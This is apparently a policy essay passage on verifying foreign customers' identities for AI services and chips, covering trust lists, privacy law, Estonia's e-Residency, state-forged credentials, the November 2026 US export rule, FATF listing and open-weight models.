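EU law has a procedure for recognising electronic signature services from other countries, but no equivalent for their digital IDs. States elsewhere can sign agreements with each other, though this quickly becomes unmanageable. If every pair of n countries needs its own agreement, the total is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

If each pair of countries needed its own recognition agreement, the 27 EU members would need 351 agreements and 190 countries would need 17,955. A shared trust list avoids this because each country joins once. The list contains the public keys of recognised issuers, so a company's software can distinguish a genuine Kenyan signature from one a forger made with his own key.

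Lists of trusted issuers already exist for passport chips and American mobile driving licences, and the EU is building them for its wallet. The EU wallet can also use the same data format as mobile licences, so a company that can read a mobile licence from Maryland would need fairly little extra software to read a German credential.

Agreeing on what a credential proves is harder. A useful list would have to show each issuer's assurance level, and somebody would have to inspect the issuers and remove those that fell short. In 2022 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, published a model law under which a country would recognise foreign identity checks that are at least as reliable as its own. The model law takes effect only in countries whose legislatures adopt it.

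Privacy law limits what a foreign company can do with an ID, even with a perfect trust list. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an American company that offers its services to people in Germany. The company needs a legal basis to collect their data, and a legal duty counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law. An order from the US Commerce Department to check nationality would not be enough, so the company would need another basis, such as legitimate interests. Member states can also set special conditions for using national identity numbers.

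Sending the data to the United States is also a problem, because the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two earlier arrangements for such transfers. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's or agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. An American investigator who wants a German customer's file may therefore have to ask German authorities for it.

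India requires companies to send Aadhaar requests from servers in India. China forbids companies to give personal data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval. In 2023 some Chinese business databases also restricted access from abroad, which makes it harder for a data centre to trace a customer's parent company.

A local identity service could avoid some of these problems by checking the customer in her own country and sending the foreign company only the answer it needs, such as whether she is a citizen of a barred country. The foreign company would then depend on the service's honesty, much as American cloud companies would have depended on their resellers under the 2024 proposal.

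### Estonia's e-Residency

A state can also issue digital IDs to foreigners. Estonia has done this since 2014 through e-Residency, which lets people set up and run an Estonian company from abroad. It does not give them citizenship or the right to live in Estonia. More than 135,000 people from 185 countries have joined, according to the programme's website. About half come from EU countries. Only about 63,000 cards are valid, because cards expire after five years.

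If a Nigerian developer holds an Estonian e-Residency card, an AI company can check the card's signature, recognise him if he returns, and find out at once if Estonia has cancelled the card. Estonia has notified e-Residency cards to the European Commission along with its ordinary ID cards, so public bodies across the EU have to accept them too. Recognition therefore makes all the other member states rely on the results of one country's screening, including its mistakes.

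The Estonian police check the background of everyone who applies for e-Residency. According to the programme's guide for applicants, doubts about a person's true identity count against an application, and the police may also refuse anyone Estonia could deny a visa.

These checks have sometimes failed. According to The Baltic Course, a regional business publication, the police did not revoke some e-residents' cards after the holders committed crimes in Estonia. Officials had no software for searching criminal records in bulk because the interior ministry's IT centre had trouble finishing it. The police had also issued cards to people whom other countries had banned from doing business. An AI company that relied on the card would not have known about either problem.

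In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia stopped issuing first-time e-residency cards to Russian and Belarusian citizens but let existing members keep theirs. The police now reject a "large proportion" of these members' renewal requests, according to ERR News' *Thousands of Russians, Belarusians still using Estonia's e-residency scheme*. Even with a police force and a screening programme, Estonia uses nationality as a rough measure of risk.

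Estonia's e-residency program could not check identities for the whole world at its present pace. ERR News' *Estonian e-residency program brought in €125 million in 2025* reports 13,828 new e-residents that year, the most in six years. At that rate, enrolling a million people would take 72 years. Estonia plans to replace the e-residency card with an app that captures applicants' biometrics remotely and compares them with a travel document. This would be much faster, but critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Estonia e-Residency generates €125M in 2025* worry that it could add identity risks.

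### When the issuer is hostile

Estonia starts from the applicant's foreign passport, so its credential too can be no more reliable than the government that issued the passport. In 2018 two Russians travelled to Britain on genuine passports in the names of Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Britain identified them as military intelligence officers using aliases and charged them with trying to murder Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. A chip reader would have confirmed that Russia had signed the passports, and a face check would have matched them to the men.

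Investigative journalists later found that the two passport numbers were only three apart, which suggested that an official had issued them together. A careful intelligence service can avoid that mistake. It could also issue false digital identities in bulk for almost nothing, whereas other attackers have to pay for each one.

How much this matters depends on what the check is supposed to do:

| Purpose of the check | Can a hostile state defeat it with its own credentials? |
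|---|---|
| Keep out all of that state's citizens | No, because they show the barred nationality |
| Keep out a particular person | Yes, by giving the person a new name |
| Limit each person to one account | Yes, by inventing people |
| Find a company's parent | Yes, if the state controls the company register |
| Make arrests possible afterwards | It doesn't have to, because it can refuse to extradite |

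A rule that bars Russians still blocks an officer who uses a false Russian name. To get the officer past the rule, Russia would need papers from another country. It might forge them, bribe an official, or have the officer acquire a second citizenship. Some countries sell citizenship to investors, though in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Malta's scheme was unlawful.

State-backed users have often found easier ways around identity checks than false credentials issued by their government. The North Korean programmers who got jobs at American companies used stolen American identities because their real ones would have been useless. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts and resellers. The possibility of false state credentials is a good reason not to rely on identity checks alone against a government, but preventing such credentials would leave these other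 methods available.

An ordinary criminal, such as a fraudster in Lagos, cannot ask his government to invent a person for him. He has to bribe a clerk, steal an identity or pay somebody to lend one, and each of these costs money and may leave a witness. A credential in his real name also helps foreign police if his government cooperates with them. It is less useful against a hacker whose country protects him, although it may still help a company keep him from returning after a ban.

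An AI company can address some of this by trusting different issuers for different claims. It might accept a Russian credential as evidence of nationality but not as proof that the holder has only one account. It could also watch for a sudden rise in new customers with credentials from one issuer. Refusing every credential from hostile states would be simpler, but it would also exclude the people those states persecute.

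### Control of the chip supply

No international body can order a data centre in Malaysia to check its customers, but the United States can threaten the centre's supply of chips. Under the November 2026 rule, US controls still apply to chips after they leave the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, a change of use abroad can require a licence even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers foreign-made servers containing American chips, however small the share of American content.

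The rule also requires licences for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for companies that have a US headquarters or ultimate parent and meet the reporting conditions. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from them, require more licences or lower their status in the export-control system. It may also blacklist foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion or temporarily ban exports to them. These threats give governments a reason to inspect data centres that they might otherwise leave alone, because one careless company could endanger the whole country's chip supply.

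The US Bureau of Industry and Security has the most leverage before chips are delivered. It cannot remotely switch off chips already in a foreign data centre, so after delivery it relies on the owner wanting more chips later or fearing a penalty. A company set up for one large purchase has much less to lose than an established operator.

### How the five governments reacted

Malaysia first responded on 18 November, when its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to follow the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had clarified the requirements. But he had received no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had re-exported chips illegally, and he wanted to see shipping documents before acting.

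On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. He said it would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had told Trump the same in Manila. The US condition is different from the November licences, which cover chips going into Malaysia, but his answer suggests that Malaysia will enforce American terms on American technology without joining a wider campaign against Chinese companies.

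Singapore defended its reputation and said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, because the country did not want to become a transit point for chips going to China. Indonesia was asking companies how the rule would affect them. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) also describes an Indonesian raid on a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Officials found unused server racks without chips, a sign that nobody had ever installed chips there.

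Brazil seemed an odd addition to a list of Southeast Asian trading centres. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) says BIS never explains the choice, and suggests the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. The licences could affect the Brazilian government's purchase of a supercomputer and private data centres it is subsidising, according to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026). The government was still assessing the impact a day after the announcement (*Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

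### Can the United States enforce it?

BIS has few people for this work. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the agency head's July testimony to a House committee, said that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The enforcement unit had 299 positions, with 25 officials stationed overseas. Kessler asked Congress for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. Malaysia alone has more than four times as many approved data-centre projects as BIS now has enforcement officials overseas.

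The shortage was worse in mid-2025, when a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* (Dorsey, 2025), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The division that handles licences had 218 employees for more than 30,000 applications a year, and a review took about 43 days. The November rule will add applications from five countries and from data centres with large Chinese customers.

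Congress has since raised the agency's budget for 2026 by 23%, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Penalties also rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, by Kessler's count. A few very large fines can push large companies to check their customers properly, but they are less likely to deter a shell company with no assets. Somebody has to find and inspect such a company while the chips are still there.

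Unclear rules are a problem as well as staffing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that the administration created a loophole in May 2025 when it dropped a Biden-era rule without making clear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences to buy chips. BIS says they always did. But its guidance a year later let companies keep using chips bought without a licence, which makes the requirement look less serious.

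Some critics blame the leadership of the Bureau of Industry and Security. In her office's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the committee that oversees export controls, attributed much of the agency's dysfunction to distrust of career staff. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule, so the officials who enforce it may have had little say in how it works.

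### FATF's public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the standard for banks' customer checks, also puts pressure on states, but through public lists rather than by withholding chips. Its "grey list" covers countries that have agreed to fix weak controls under supervision, and its "black list" covers the worst cases, which in 2025 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Banks around the world then treat customers from these countries as riskier.

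The lists appear to reduce the money flowing into listed countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced these inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's economic output. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect on international bank payments. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, while the number they sent did not change. Countries with weak controls often have other economic problems, so neither study can perfectly isolate the effect of listing.

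Governments respond to this pressure. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing made countries quicker to adopt laws against terrorist financing. But new laws may not change how banks and company-formation firms behave, since the shell-company experiments found no improvement after countries tightened their ownership rules.

FATF gives a listed country a plan with specific tasks and removes it once reviewers are satisfied. Nigeria and South Africa joined the grey list in 2023 and left it in 2025. BIS's summary of the November rule sets out no comparable way off the list of five, and Brazil doesn't know what it did wrong. Published criteria for removal, such as regular inspections of large data centres and prompt answers to US enquiries, would give these governments something to work towards. Many countries run FATF jointly, and Singapore would probably accept criticism more easily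 from such a group than from a government whose companies are exempt from the licences.

### Going elsewhere

Barred customers can look for a provider outside the rules. Those who need large amounts of computing power have limited choice because the US rule covers American chips in data centres in any foreign country. The Straits Times reported in *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) that Chinese developers had been training models in Malaysia and Thailand. They could now split their work among small data centres or use Chinese chips. But FDD cites procurement documents showing that the Chinese military kept buying Nvidia chips even as it used more Huawei processors, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet a full replacement.

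A customer refused by one AI company has many other options, including downloadable open-weight models, which need no account. A skilled user can also remove the safeguards from these models.

An identity check on a closed model can keep an ability out of reach only until open models catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that they were about three months behind. In 2026, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* called the usual claim of a lag of "months" hard to prove, but agreed that the gap had narrowed sharply. Some open models were approaching the frontier on tests of hacking ability, although closed models remained better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw.

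A delay of a few months can still be valuable. If a new model finds serious flaws in widely used software, defenders can use the time to fix them before attackers have an equally good tool. A delay helps much less with knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, because a few months is too short to protect people against such a pathogen.

Compute checks do little to stop people from running open models. One or two servers with eight advanced chips each can run a large model, and the November rule starts at roughly 760 H100s. Controls on compute can slow the training of new open models, but they cannot remove the copies already stored on thousands of hard drives.

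Strict checks might also make open models more popular. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. American restrictions explain only part of these models' appeal, which also comes from their cost and adaptability. But governments will probably consider that they can keep using an open model they have downloaded, whereas a foreign government could cut off their access to a closed one.

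### Depending on decisions in Washington

The US government has a serious security argument for accepting these drawbacks. BIS says that large amounts of computing power could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. According to FDD, the Chinese military planned to use Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. If a company in Shenzhen can rent those chips in Johor, a ban on shipping them to China achieves much less.

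Inconsistent American policy weakens the argument. FDD points out that the administration has also approved sales to China of advanced chips, including one that parts of China's defence industry had asked for, in return for a share of the revenue. Foreign governments may reasonably wonder why their data centres need stricter checks than direct sales to China.

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made allies worry that they could lose a frontier model overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its government. RUSI expects this to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty". The European Commission has proposed a package to develop European AI and computing infrastructure, and a group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, has announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence.

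An ally could have an excellent digital identity system and still lose access in this way. The June order treated a verified Estonian official the same as an anonymous user in Moscow, because both were foreigners. Better identity checks would protect allied users only if the United States agreed in advance to admit people who passed them, as it did in late June for the foreign employees of approved organisations.

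Microsoft has tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But a court case can take months, and Anthropic had to cut off its customers the same evening.
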